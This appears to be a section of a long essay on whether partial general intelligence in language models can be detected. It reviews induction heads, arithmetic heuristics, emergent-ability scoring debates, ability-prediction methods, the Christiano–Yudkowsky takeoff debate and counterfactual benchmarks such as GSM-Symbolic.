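Language models are far too large for anyone to understand completely, but researchers have identified some of their parts. One is the induction head, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic describe in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. It is a type of attention head, a component that brings forward information from earlier in the text. An induction head finds an earlier place where the current word appeared and makes the word that followed it more likely to come next. If "Mrs Dursley" has already appeared, for instance, it makes "Dursley" more likely after another "Mrs". This usually improves predictions, though it made models worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" in a passage from *Harry Potter*.

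The rule works for any pair of words. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by showing a model a random sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) twice in a row. Since the sequence is random, the model can't have memorised it in training.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" examines how much induction heads contribute to in-context learning, a model's ability to use what it has just read. It measures this ability by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats. At 0.4 nats, a model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. Induction heads appeared during the same period.

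A third factor could have caused both changes, so the researchers altered the models to test this. One-layer models normally can't form induction heads, because an induction head needs another head in an earlier layer to record which word came before each word. When the researchers gave one-layer models another way to get this information, those models too developed in-context learning. Switching off the induction heads in the simplest small models removed almost all of their in-context learning. For large models, the evidence was only correlational.

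Later experiments partly filled this gap. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on made-up sequences. With their induction heads switched off, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and one with 3 billion did much worse but still better than chance. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen other heads had little effect. These models are small by current standards.

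Induction heads are a general mechanism in that they work on almost any text, but looking for a repeated word is far from general intelligence. Olsson and colleagues suspect that the same heads also match words that are similar but not identical, which would make them much more useful.

Induction heads also differ from the addition circuit in giving little warning. They appeared at about the same time as the improved predictions, so looking inside the model wouldn't have revealed the change thousands of steps before a good test did. Theory may sometimes help predict when the heads will appear, though. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that in a simplified model, the time until an induction head appears grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the time.

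### Arithmetic by many small rules

Looking inside can also reveal that an ability is less general than it appears. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined how language models solve problems such as 226 − 68. The researchers concluded that Llama3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, uses a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules, rather than memorised answers or a method like the column subtraction taught in school.

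For example, one neuron responds to subtraction problems whose answer is between 150 and 180, and makes every number in that range more likely. Suppose another neuron does the same for numbers that end in 8. Together they make 158, 168 and 178 the most likely answers, and a few more rules like these would be enough to pick out 158. Each rule applies to many problems, but none is a method for subtracting.

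Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one rule of this kind. Switching off all the neurons for one rule reduced accuracy on the problems it applied to by about 29 points on average, from about 95%. Accuracy fell less on other problems. Most of the remaining accuracy probably came from the other rules, since several apply to each problem.

They also examined saved versions of another model, Pythia-6.9B, from different stages of its training. In the earliest version that was good at arithmetic, the rules already accounted for most of its performance, and more of the final rules appeared gradually. Unlike in the small network, there was no sign of a general method developing that would later take over.

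With enough narrow rules, a model can solve many subtraction problems it has never seen without having memorised the answers or learned a general method. A tester who found that it hadn't memorised the answers might wrongly credit it with knowing how to subtract, even though a rule about answers between 150 and 180 is useless for ten-digit numbers.

The result may not apply to every model. The models in this study read a number like 226 as a single token, whereas column subtraction requires separate digits. Nikankin and colleagues say a model that reads one digit at a time might work differently. A model can also write out its steps, which these experiments didn't allow.

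### Separating recall from reasoning

A more ambitious approach is to remove memorisation from a whole model and test what it can still do. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* tries this with OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data. In three of the model's layers, the researchers removed the directions in the weights that barely affect its average error, which tend to be used for memorisation, then retested the model.

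| Task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |
| Maths | 66–74% |
| Recalling facts | 74–86% |
| Finding facts in a text provided | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

Reciting text and logical reasoning depend largely on different directions. In one maths problem, about the number of sheep in three cities, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. This fits the finding that arithmetic relies on many specialised rules, though the researchers say the model could also contain a more general but fragile method.

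The edit also did some damage to the model's predictions on ordinary text, leaving it about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 23 equally likely tokens instead of 19.

A more serious problem is that the method may separate what is common in training data from what is rare, rather than memory from reasoning. The edited model was still about as good at naming a country's largest city, which is plainly a matter of memory, but its score for naming the heads of companies fell by 78%. Facts about largest cities are more common in training data. So a skill can survive the edit because the model uses it often, even if it isn't general. The edit could also remove a small general mechanism that the model rarely uses, which is what someone looking for one per cent of general intelligence hopes to find.

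### Looking for an unknown circuit

Restricted and excluded loss would be hard to use for recognising partial general intelligence. Nanda and colleagues could calculate them only because they already knew the five key frequencies of the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* says that researchers typically derive progress measures from the completed mechanism. The only completed general intelligence available to study is the human brain, and nobody understands it well enough to know which circuits to look for in a machine.

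Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their measures apply only to small networks doing one task, and that even in those networks they couldn't predict when the jump would come.

Defenders of looking inside can reply that an observer can test for a general mechanism without knowing what the circuit looks like. The observer finds a component that matters for one task, disables it, and sees what happens to tasks of completely different kinds. Breaking part of the chess program in the box of ten unconnected programs would affect only chess, while breaking a general mechanism should affect almost everything the system does.

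*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough recent experiment of this kind, covering 46 tasks and six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, the researchers used pairs of similar questions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, to find the 0.1% of neurons that contributed most to the answer. They then replaced those neurons' activity with their activity on the other question in the pair, and measured accuracy on all the other tasks.

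| Neurons important for | Fall in accuracy on tasks of the same kind | Fall on other kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Less than 0.5% |
| Maths, logic and programming | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Reasoning about physical objects | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Reasoning about people | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Neurons that matter for arithmetic often also matter for programming, but hardly matter for working out how someone feels. This is evidence of mechanisms that are general only within one domain. If general intelligence required a single mechanism behind every ability, this would be evidence against general intelligence in the six models. But Han and colleagues chose their four groups because the human brain uses a different network for each. People have general intelligence despite this division, so a machine might too.

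The experiment could also have missed a more general mechanism. It looked only for neurons that behave differently on the two questions in a pair, so a component that helps in the same way on both would not show up. It also left out attention heads, which include induction heads.

Some heads seem to serve several kinds of task. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) examines the small language model OLMoE, in which one group of heads attends to the previous token. Disabling this group reduced accuracy by 57.6 points on continuing sequences and by 37.6 points on keeping track of variables. Disabling the heads that had looked specialised for those tasks reduced accuracy by only 1.7 and 9.2 points, so it isn't enough to find a component that looks specialised for a task. The previous-token group was also the most important group found for judging which of two numbers is greater.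 On a fourth task, however, the model did better without it, and other models relied on different heads.

A component can also be necessary for many tasks without being intelligent. Unplugging a computer stops every program on it, but the power cable isn't a general problem solver. Removing random components helps to rule out one simple version of this mistake, which is to credit a component when the model failed only because it lost too many parts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares each circuit with a random set of the same number and types of components. But a power cable would usually still seem special in such a comparison, because a random set of computer parts would rarely include it, so researchers still have to work out what the component does.

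*On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reports that disabling the parts of a model that help it reason about people's beliefs also made it worse at understanding implied meanings and at keeping track of things mentioned in a text. The effects on other tasks were less consistent. The paper suggests that reasoning about beliefs and understanding implied meanings may both depend on keeping track of what a text mentions, which is a much more specific claim than that the three abilities share a component. However, disabling these parts did only slightly more damage than disabling others.

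The biggest difficulty with applying this approach to weak systems is that it has a floor effect of its own. Han and colleagues used only tasks on which their models answered both questions in a pair correctly at least 60% of the time. They also tried GPT-2, an older and much weaker model that did no better than chance on the reasoning tasks. They could separate its language neurons from the rest, but they could not separate the neurons for the three kinds of reasoning from one another. A partly formed circuit like the one in the addition network might produce too few correct answers for researchers to locate it.

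Researchers could get around this by starting with a strong model, finding components that serve many unlike tasks, and tracing them back through saved versions from earlier in its training. Nikankin and colleagues did much the same for arithmetic. The results would show what the early stages of a general mechanism look like in at least one design, and researchers could look for the same signs in new models of that design while they were still weak. The method would be less help with a system built on completely different principles.

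## Whether a small ability shows gradually or suddenly

Researchers can trace a mechanism back through a model's training only if they can detect it before it is complete. If abilities grow smoothly, a system with one per cent of general intelligence should differ measurably from a system with none. If abilities appear only when they are nearly complete, as Goertzel predicted for most AGI programs, there may be nothing to find until very late. Language models are good for testing this because developers have trained similar designs at many sizes.

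### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of apparent jumps in ability. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models don't have it and larger ones do. As models grow, their scores on tests of these abilities stay near chance and then rise well above it.

| Task | Model that first showed the ability | Parameters |
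|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Adding and subtracting four- or five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| TruthfulQA, questions chosen to catch out GPT-3 | Gopher | 280 billion |
| Word in Context, deciding whether a word means the same in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion |

Results on the Word in Context benchmark show that a chance-level score can be mistaken for proof of a dead end. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause. PaLM later succeeded with much the same design and about three times as many parameters.

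The sizes in the table aren't fixed thresholds. Wei and colleagues warn that better training data can lower them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) mentions a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters that beat the largest GPT-3 on MMLU.

### All-or-nothing scoring

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a task has ten independent steps and a system gets credit only if it does all ten correctly. If it gets each step right with probability p, it completes the task with probability p¹⁰.

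| Reliability on each step | Tasks completed | Average steps correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 80% | 11% | 8 |
| 95% | 60% | 9.5 |

If a task has ten independent steps that must all succeed, raising the reliability of each step from 50% to 80% raises the completion rate by only 11 points, while going from 80% to 95% raises it by 49. Someone who counted only completed tasks would see almost no progress and then a sudden jump, while someone who gave partial credit for correct steps would see steady progress.

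Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on four models from the GPT-3 family, which had to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When only completely correct answers counted, the ability to produce long answers seemed to appear suddenly. When they rescored the same answers by the number of changes needed to correct them, scores improved smoothly with model size. They also tested the models on more questions and found that even the smallest model gave completely correct answers more often than chance.

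"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports a similar pattern in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks from many contributors. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match with the correct answer, and the other gives a point only if the model rates the correct option as the most likely. Both rules are very common, so the 92% is weaker evidence than it seems that the scoring causes the jumps. Jumps in Google's LaMDA models provide better evidence, because they disappeared when the researchers switched to the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the probabilities a model gives to the options.

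The ten-step calculation depends on the steps being independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit isn't true of real answers. A system that got every step right in half of the tasks and every step wrong in the other half would also get 50% of the steps right, but it would complete 50% of the tasks instead of 0.1%.

Wei and colleagues had already considered the effect of all-or-nothing scoring. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models assigned increasing probability to the correct answers even while their ordinary scores stayed near chance. But they thought all-or-nothing scoring was at best an incomplete explanation for sudden jumps, because jumps also occur on tasks where the model only chooses between a few options.

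A smooth score can also improve for the wrong reason. On a question with four options, a model that gives 25% to the correct one and 75% to a wrong one has a Brier score of 0.75² + 0.75² = 1.125, where lower is better. A model that gives 25% to every option is only guessing, but it scores 0.75. Both models give the correct answer the same probability, and the second scores better because it spreads the rest across three wrong answers instead of putting it all on one. Du and colleagues warn that a better Brier score doesn't always mean that a model has improved at the task.

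*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces the difficulty of predicting multiple-choice results to the same source. To predict whether a larger model will choose the correct option, a researcher has to predict how much probability it will give each wrong option.

### Looking for one success in a thousand

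Partial credit requires someone to decide what counts as a step. The alternative is to keep the strict scoring and make many more attempts. At a success rate of 0.1%, a test with 100 questions has only about a 10% chance of recording even one success. To have a 95% chance, a tester needs n attempts, where:

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ = 0.95

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 3,000

A system's success is evidence of ability only if guessing would succeed less often than the system does. If each of the ten steps is a choice between yes and no, guessing would also get 50% of the steps right, so the system in the first row of the table may have no ability. If each step is a choice of one digit from ten, guessing would complete only one task in 10 billion. Between these extremes, a guesser that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts has a 26% chance of at least one success in 3,000 attempts. For a guesser that succeeds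 once in a million attempts, the chance is 0.3%.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) developed a method like this in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. A model attempts a task repeatedly until it has succeeded once or twice, up to a limit of about 100,000 attempts. The estimated success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. They then fit this formula to models of different sizes:

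Success rate = exp(−c × N^(−α))

N is the number of parameters, and c and α are constants for the task. Each time the model doubles in size, the logarithm of the success rate moves towards zero by the same percentage. Here is an invented example in which it shrinks by 20% with each doubling:

| Relative size of the model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% |
| 4 | 0.06% |
| 16 | 0.9% |
| 64 | 5% |

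An ordinary test would probably record zero for the first two models. With enough attempts, a tester could measure the ability in both and predict it in the other two.

Hu and colleagues trained models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and used them to predict the results of one with 2.4 billion. On a set of programming problems, their best prediction was 5.987% and the actual result was 5.990%. They also tested the method on naming films from emoji, which other researchers had cited as an emergent ability. They predicted 0.31% and the result was 0.26%. The prediction was about a fifth too high, but far better than extrapolating from scores of zero. The largest model was only 1.6 times the size of the next largest, so these results don't show that the method works across much larger gaps in size.

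The method also works poorly on multiple-choice questions, where lucky guesses hide small improvements. Even with the film titles, Hu and colleagues had to remove common words such as "it", which a model might produce by accident.

Hu and colleagues found a more worrying limit when they tested eight tasks in which a model has to pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples. On three of them, some of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts. On the other five, success rates rose faster than the formula allows. The tasks having many steps can't explain this acceleration. Hu and colleagues prove that if each step follows the formula, the whole task improves no faster than the formula predicts, because the hardest step increasingly holds it back.

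They suggest that the models contain several circuits for the same task, and that a better one takes over as the models grow. They tested this only loosely. If they are right, an early success may come from a circuit that is later replaced, and may reveal little about its replacement.

### Predicting abilities by fine-tuning

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, use extra training to bring an ability forward. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little more on examples of one task. They noticed that fine-tuned models begin to do better than chance at an earlier stage than models that see only a few examples in the prompt, and that more fine-tuning data moves this point earlier still. Their method has three steps:

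1. Fine-tune several weak versions of a model, using different amounts of data.
2. For each amount of data, find how good the model has to be at predicting text before its scores on the task start to rise.
3. Fit a curve to these points and extend it back to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

The researchers based their predictions only on versions of a model with 3 billion parameters, which were at or near chance on all four tasks. They then checked the predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The predictions were accurate for all four tasks but didn't give much warning. The first models to succeed at MMLU used only about 4.3 times as much computing power as the strongest model needed to make the prediction. The figure was 3.9 times for school maths problems, 2.3 for judging grammar and 1.9 for common-sense questions.

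Snell and colleagues also don't know whether fine-tuning brings out an ability the model already has or speeds up the development of a new one. This makes the method hard to use for recognising partial general intelligence, because fine-tuning on a thousand maths problems might just turn a weak general system into a narrow maths program. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) tries to separate the two possibilities for one ability, working out who did what to whom in a sentence. It compares what researchers can read from a model with its weights frozen to how well the model does after full fine-tuning.

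The tasks that matter most for general intelligence require many different skills together, and Snell and colleagues add that fine-tuning may work less well on such tasks.

### Jumps that better scoring doesn't remove

Some abilities still appear suddenly when researchers change how they score them. Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models on the same kind of data and tested them on 12 sets of questions. On eight sets, scores rose steadily as the models got better at predicting text. On the other four, including MMLU and school maths problems, scores stayed at chance until the models' training loss fell to about 2.2. MMLU results stayed flat up to the same point even when the researchers measured the probability that a model assigned to the correct answer.

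A model may have learned something useful for MMLU before its score jumps. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, attribute jumps on MMLU to learning the multiple-choice format. For example, a model might know some history but not know to answer with a letter such as B.

Zhao and colleagues also show that a jump can depend partly on chance. They trained hundreds of small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Models with the same design and number of parameters differed only in their random starting points and the order of their training data, yet at many sizes they split into a group that could do the longer sums and a group that mostly couldn't. The split remained when the researchers used a continuous measure of error. As the models got larger, the share that succeeded rose fairly smoothly.

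Suppose that 10%, 40%, 70% and 95% of training runs produce a certain ability at four increasing model sizes. A researcher who trains one model at each size might get fail, fail, success, success, and conclude that the ability appears at the third size. Another researcher might see it appear at the second. If each trained 100 models at every size, both would see the success rate rise gradually. A tester with only one failed model can't tell whether models of that size always fail or only sometimes do.

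*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens inside models when they acquire an ability. In one task, a model has to continue a sequence of numbers that has begun to repeat. The probability it gives to the correct number stays tiny for much of training, then jumps between one saved version of the model and the next.

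The researchers took the attention patterns, which determine what earlier text a model draws on, from 16 attention heads in the later version. When they put these patterns into the version just before the jump, it could do the task. So the earlier version already had most of what it needed, and was only drawing on the wrong parts of the text. This is evidence that it had made partial progress while its score was still close to zero. However, the method can't give advance warning of a jump, because the researchers had to take the missing patterns from a model that had already succeeded.

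Other work suggests that some thresholds are unavoidable. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can solve only if it has enough layers. A model with one layer too few may learn parts of the solution, but it cannot complete the task however long it is trained.

Not every irregular result is a sudden jump. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 (39%). The other 28 included tasks where scores fell, went up and down, or showed no trend as models improved at predicting text. Results for the same task could also differ between studies. Scores on common-sense questions rose and fell in one set of experiments but improved smoothly in another that used a different number of answer choices,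 among other changes.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes that choosing the scoring carefully reduces the irregularity but doesn't eliminate it. Schaeffer and colleagues were therefore right that scores that stay at zero are poor evidence of no progress, but the later experiments show that changing the scoring doesn't always reveal the progress. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a claim of a sudden jump is stronger if the jump also appears with other scoring rules, subsets of questions and prompts, and if researchers can find a corresponding change in the mechanism.

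### Christiano, Yudkowsky and the chimpanzees

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who study the risks of advanced AI, have argued about a larger version of this question. Christiano argues in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that it is easier to work out how to make a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so someone will build a slightly worse AGI before anyone builds a real one. He expects even this weaker system to transform the world.

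Christiano proposed an economic test. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the world economy doubles about every 25 years, and he expects it to double over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period.

Yudkowsky expects more of a threshold, and his side of the debate relies heavily on human evolution. As *Continuing the takeoffs debate* summarises the argument, humans became far more capable within a few million years of splitting from chimpanzees, much faster than earlier evolution would have suggested, and AI might do the same. Yudkowsky also expects AI systems to have little effect on the economy until one is powerful enough to bypass it.

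Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting strongly for general intelligence before humans. If so, the chimpanzee's abilities don't show what strong selection for intelligence would produce, and capabilities could improve quickly once that selection began. AI developers are already trying to build general intelligence, so they have fewer easy improvements left to discover all at once.

Richard Ngo, another participant in the debate, points out that people can do whatever parts of a job an AI can't, whereas early humans had no other intelligent species to do what they couldn't or to teach them culture. AI's usefulness should therefore grow more smoothly than ours did.

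Much of this disagreement is about usefulness, which can appear suddenly even when the mechanism behind it grows gradually. An engineer can measure a bridge's progress across a river, but nobody can drive over it when it reaches only 95% of the way. Similarly, in the small network that learned modular addition, the general circuit grew for thousands of training steps before the network's answers to new questions improved.

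Chimpanzees have almost no effect on the world economy, but a psychologist who gave them suitable tests would find memory, tool use and some understanding of other minds. Even if usefulness rose sharply at some threshold between chimpanzees and humans, part of general intelligence was detectable before that threshold. The psychologist might still have been unable to predict from those results that the chimpanzee's relatives would go to the Moon.

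Usefulness can grow smoothly even if the mechanisms behind it don't. If a model learns 1,000 skills, each suddenly but at a different time, its average score will rise almost smoothly. GDP also combines millions of activities. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* supports Christiano with a graph of British GDP on which the Industrial Revolution is barely noticeable, but a single invention could have gone from useless to essential in a year without noticeably changing the graph.

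The growth of the mechanism matters more for recognising a fraction of general intelligence. Observers may be able to detect that growth in a system that is still useless, like Goertzel and Wigmore's with six components, or in one that scores near zero, as Opus 4.7 did on ARC-AGI-3.

### The observation that would settle it

Zhao and colleagues' experiments suggest a direct test. Researchers could train 20 copies of the same system at a size where about half eventually learn to handle many unfamiliar kinds of task. While all 20 still scored no better than chance on ordinary tests, other researchers would examine them using repeated sampling, partial credit, fine-tuning and measurements of their internals. They would record which ten looked most promising before training continued.

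If exactly ten copies went on to succeed, a guesser would have one chance in 184,756 of naming all of them. A correct list would show that the ability had left detectable traces while the ordinary test still showed nothing. The researchers would need to repeat the experiment with other network designs, because a sign that works for one may not work for another.

A list no better than chance would be harder to interpret, because the traces might not exist yet or the researchers might not know where to look. The predictions would support the sudden view only if they kept failing until just before the jump, even after the researchers had studied the successful copies and improved their methods. Nobody has yet run this test for an ability as broad as general intelligence.

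## Whether a passed test shows general ability or a fit to the test

Suppose researchers ran the experiment with 20 copies, and ten later passed tests on many unfamiliar kinds of task. Someone would still have to find out whether those ten had learned something general or had only come to fit the tests. Roitblat points out that a pass doesn't logically prove either. But testers can learn how narrow systems pass, then change the test so that the same trick no longer works.

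### How a narrow method passes

In the early 1900s, a German horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers to his owner's sums with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then had people ask Hans questions without knowing the answers, and Hans usually got them wrong. Hans had been watching for tiny movements people unknowingly made when he reached the right number. The sums were no harder than before, so a horse that could add would have done just as well as before.

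AI systems also get help from the people who pose the problems. Hawkins (2025), in *Improving AGI Evaluation*, grades tasks by how much a system has to work out for itself. In one example, a system processes documents using a job manual in which some rules occasionally conflict. The tester can provide only the manual, or can also mention that rules 7 and 42 may conflict and that some cases have to go to a manager. A system that succeeds only with these hints hasn't shown that it can notice a conflict. A harness can give similar help, which is partly why GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 caused an argument.

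Narrow systems can also pass because of contamination, where test material appears in their training data, or because the questions contain a shortcut, such as the association between "fear" and councilmen in the older pronoun puzzles.

Training aimed at a particular format is harder to spot. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Phi-3.5, on 10,000 school maths problems, each with one more condition than usual. It became slightly better at new problems with one extra condition but worse at problems with two. If the training had made it better at solving problems in general, it should have improved at both.

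### Familiar tasks with unfamiliar rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues tested language models roughly the way Pfungst tested Hans. They took 11 tasks that the models were supposed to be good at and changed the rules while keeping the reasoning much the same. For example, 57 + 26 is 83 in ordinary arithmetic but 84 in base 9, where people carry at nine instead of ten, and someone who understands carrying can do both.

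Here are some of GPT-4's results when the researchers asked it to think step by step:

| Task | Changed rule | Usual score | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98% | 39% |
| Predicting what a program will do | Lists are numbered from 1 instead of 0 | 74% | 25% |
| Deciding whether a conclusion follows | The premises contradict common sense | 99% | 83% |
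| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 88% | 54% |
| Completing a set in a card game | One of the matching rules is inverted | 100% | 61% |

Guessing would give 50% on the chess task, so GPT-4 had almost no ability left there. The three other models in the study were generally weaker, and GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 99% in base 10 to 10% in base 9.

A model might fail just because it ignored or misunderstood the new rule. To check this, Wu and colleagues also asked much easier questions, such as which number comes after a given number in base 9. GPT-4 got 90% of these right, and it always gave the correct new positions of the knights and bishops. So misunderstanding the rule explains only a small part of its drop in accuracy.

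A more serious objection is that the changed tasks may be harder. Sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average, and a musician asked for a note from a tune in an unusual key may first have to recall the tune in its usual key. But difficulty doesn't explain how GPT-4's scores varied between bases. It scored 60% in base 8 and 74% in base 16, which are common in computing, but only 39% in base 9 and 57% in base 11, which are rare. Base 9 is closer to ordinary arithmetic than base 8 is, so familiarity seems to matter more than the size of the change.

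Still, 39% is far better than guessing. Like the occasional correct ten-digit sum from the program with stored answers, it suggests some general routine, although base 9 appears in textbooks and on the internet. Wu and colleagues think that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum, and that the models they tested did some of each.

When GPT-4 first saw worked examples in base 9, it improved quickly:

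| Worked examples | Score in base 9 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 39% |
| 1 | 48% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 16 | 88% |

Wu and colleagues emphasise that GPT-4 still scored more than 11 points below the 99.9% it achieved in base 10. But for someone looking for partial general intelligence, the improvement is at least as interesting as the gap, because a system that could only recite answers from base 10 would gain very little from four examples in another base. The examples may have helped GPT-4 use something it had learned in training rather than learn something new. Testing it on a number system that nobody had used before would help to distinguish these possibilities.

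All four models date from early 2023 or earlier. Newer models handle unfamiliar rules much better, at least in ARC-AGI-3's games, but that improvement doesn't show how much of GPT-4's success in 2023 came from recitation.

### The same problem with different numbers

Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, made a smaller change than Wu and colleagues, who changed the rules of a task. They took 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school maths questions, and turned each into a template with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times, which gave 5,000 new problems that needed the same steps as the originals. They also made versions with extra conditions, and versions with a detail that sounds relevant but shouldn't affect the answer.

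In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. Adding a condition that lowers the rate to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes reduces the cost to $24. Adding a second condition, 25% off any bill over $10, reduces it to $18.

They tested 25 models, including these four:

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant detail |
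|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88% | 82% | 45% | 22% |
| Gemma2-27b | 92% | 88% | 63% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 95% | 88% | 63% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 93% | 94% | 77% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were matching patterns from their training data instead of reasoning. The paper got a lot of attention, but its evidence from changing the names and numbers in test questions is weak.

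They were struck, for instance, by how much each model's score varied between the 50 versions of the test. Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart. But if a model has a 79% chance of getting each of 100 independent questions right, its score will typically be off by about:

√(0.79 × 0.21 / 100) ≈ 4 percentage points

Over 50 such tests, a gap of 12 points between the best and worst scores is, if anything, smaller than one would expect by chance. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts) makes this argument in more detail. The gap is probably smaller because each version of the test uses the same 100 templates, so the questions aren't really independent.

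On average, 22 of the 25 models scored lower on the new problems than on the originals, but the new problems often had bigger numbers. In a problem about a child's toys, the original total was 62, while the template for new versions allowed only totals between 100 and 500. The ICLR Blogposts analysis estimates that Phi-3.5-mini would get all the arithmetic in this problem right 86.6% of the time with smaller, more realistic numbers, compared with 82.1% with the template's numbers. That difference of 4.5 points is about three-quarters of the size of the model's overall drop of 5.9 points, though it comes from only one of the 100 problems. Some of the lower scores may therefore reflect arithmetic mistakes with bigger numbers rather than a failure to understand the problems.

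Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the models, using a statistical method that allows for some templates being harder than others. Only eight models showed a statistically significant change, and only four did after adjusting for the size of the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues now accept, in an appendix, that their results wouldn't be significant under their critics' assumptions, which they don't share.

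The other 12 models' scores may also have dropped, since a real drop of a few points is easy to miss with only 100 original problems. Eight of the 20 results were significant, well above the one expected by chance.

The eight models also seem to have failed for different reasons. The drop disappeared for phi-2 when it could write a short program to do the calculations, so its weakness was probably arithmetic. A small Gemma model did about equally well on old and new problems when it had to list the quantities first, which suggests that it had been losing track of what each number referred to. Długosz and colleagues found only two models for which reliance on patterns from training was the only explanation they had for the drop. All the models they tested are small and no longer new.

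The statistical mistakes in this debate are typical of the field. Few of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, so when a model's score drops from 88% to 82%, readers often can't tell whether the drop is due to chance.

### Whether five small kiwis count

Adding irrelevant details to problems lowers scores by far more than chance could explain. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. OpenAI's o1-mini and the small model Llama3-8B both subtracted the five and got 185.

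*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the models were making a reasonable guess about what the question meant, since people usually mention a detail like the small kiwis only if it matters. Apple never released this part of its test, so the post used Claude Opus 4.6 to add a new irrelevant detail to each of 945 problems. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 then did much worse, as models had in 2024.

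But many of the details were relevant. One was that three of a basketball player's baskets had turned out to be worth two points instead of three, which should change his total. GPT-5.5 checked all 945 and judged only 117 to be irrelevant. On those 117, the three models' scores fell by 0 to 2 points, which isn't statistically different from zero.

GPT-4o's result is the most informative because the same model lost 32 points in Apple's test. Its drop nearly vanished when only the questions changed, so progress in AI can't explain the difference. A sample of 117 questions could hide a drop of a few points, but not one of 32.

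However, a filter that removes 88% of the details may keep mainly those that are easy to ignore, such as the fact that some boys in a class are siblings of some of the girls. A model that was bad at ignoring tempting details would also do well on those. GPT-5.5 and a second AI checker, Opus, often disagreed about which details to keep, although the drop was close to zero with either selection.

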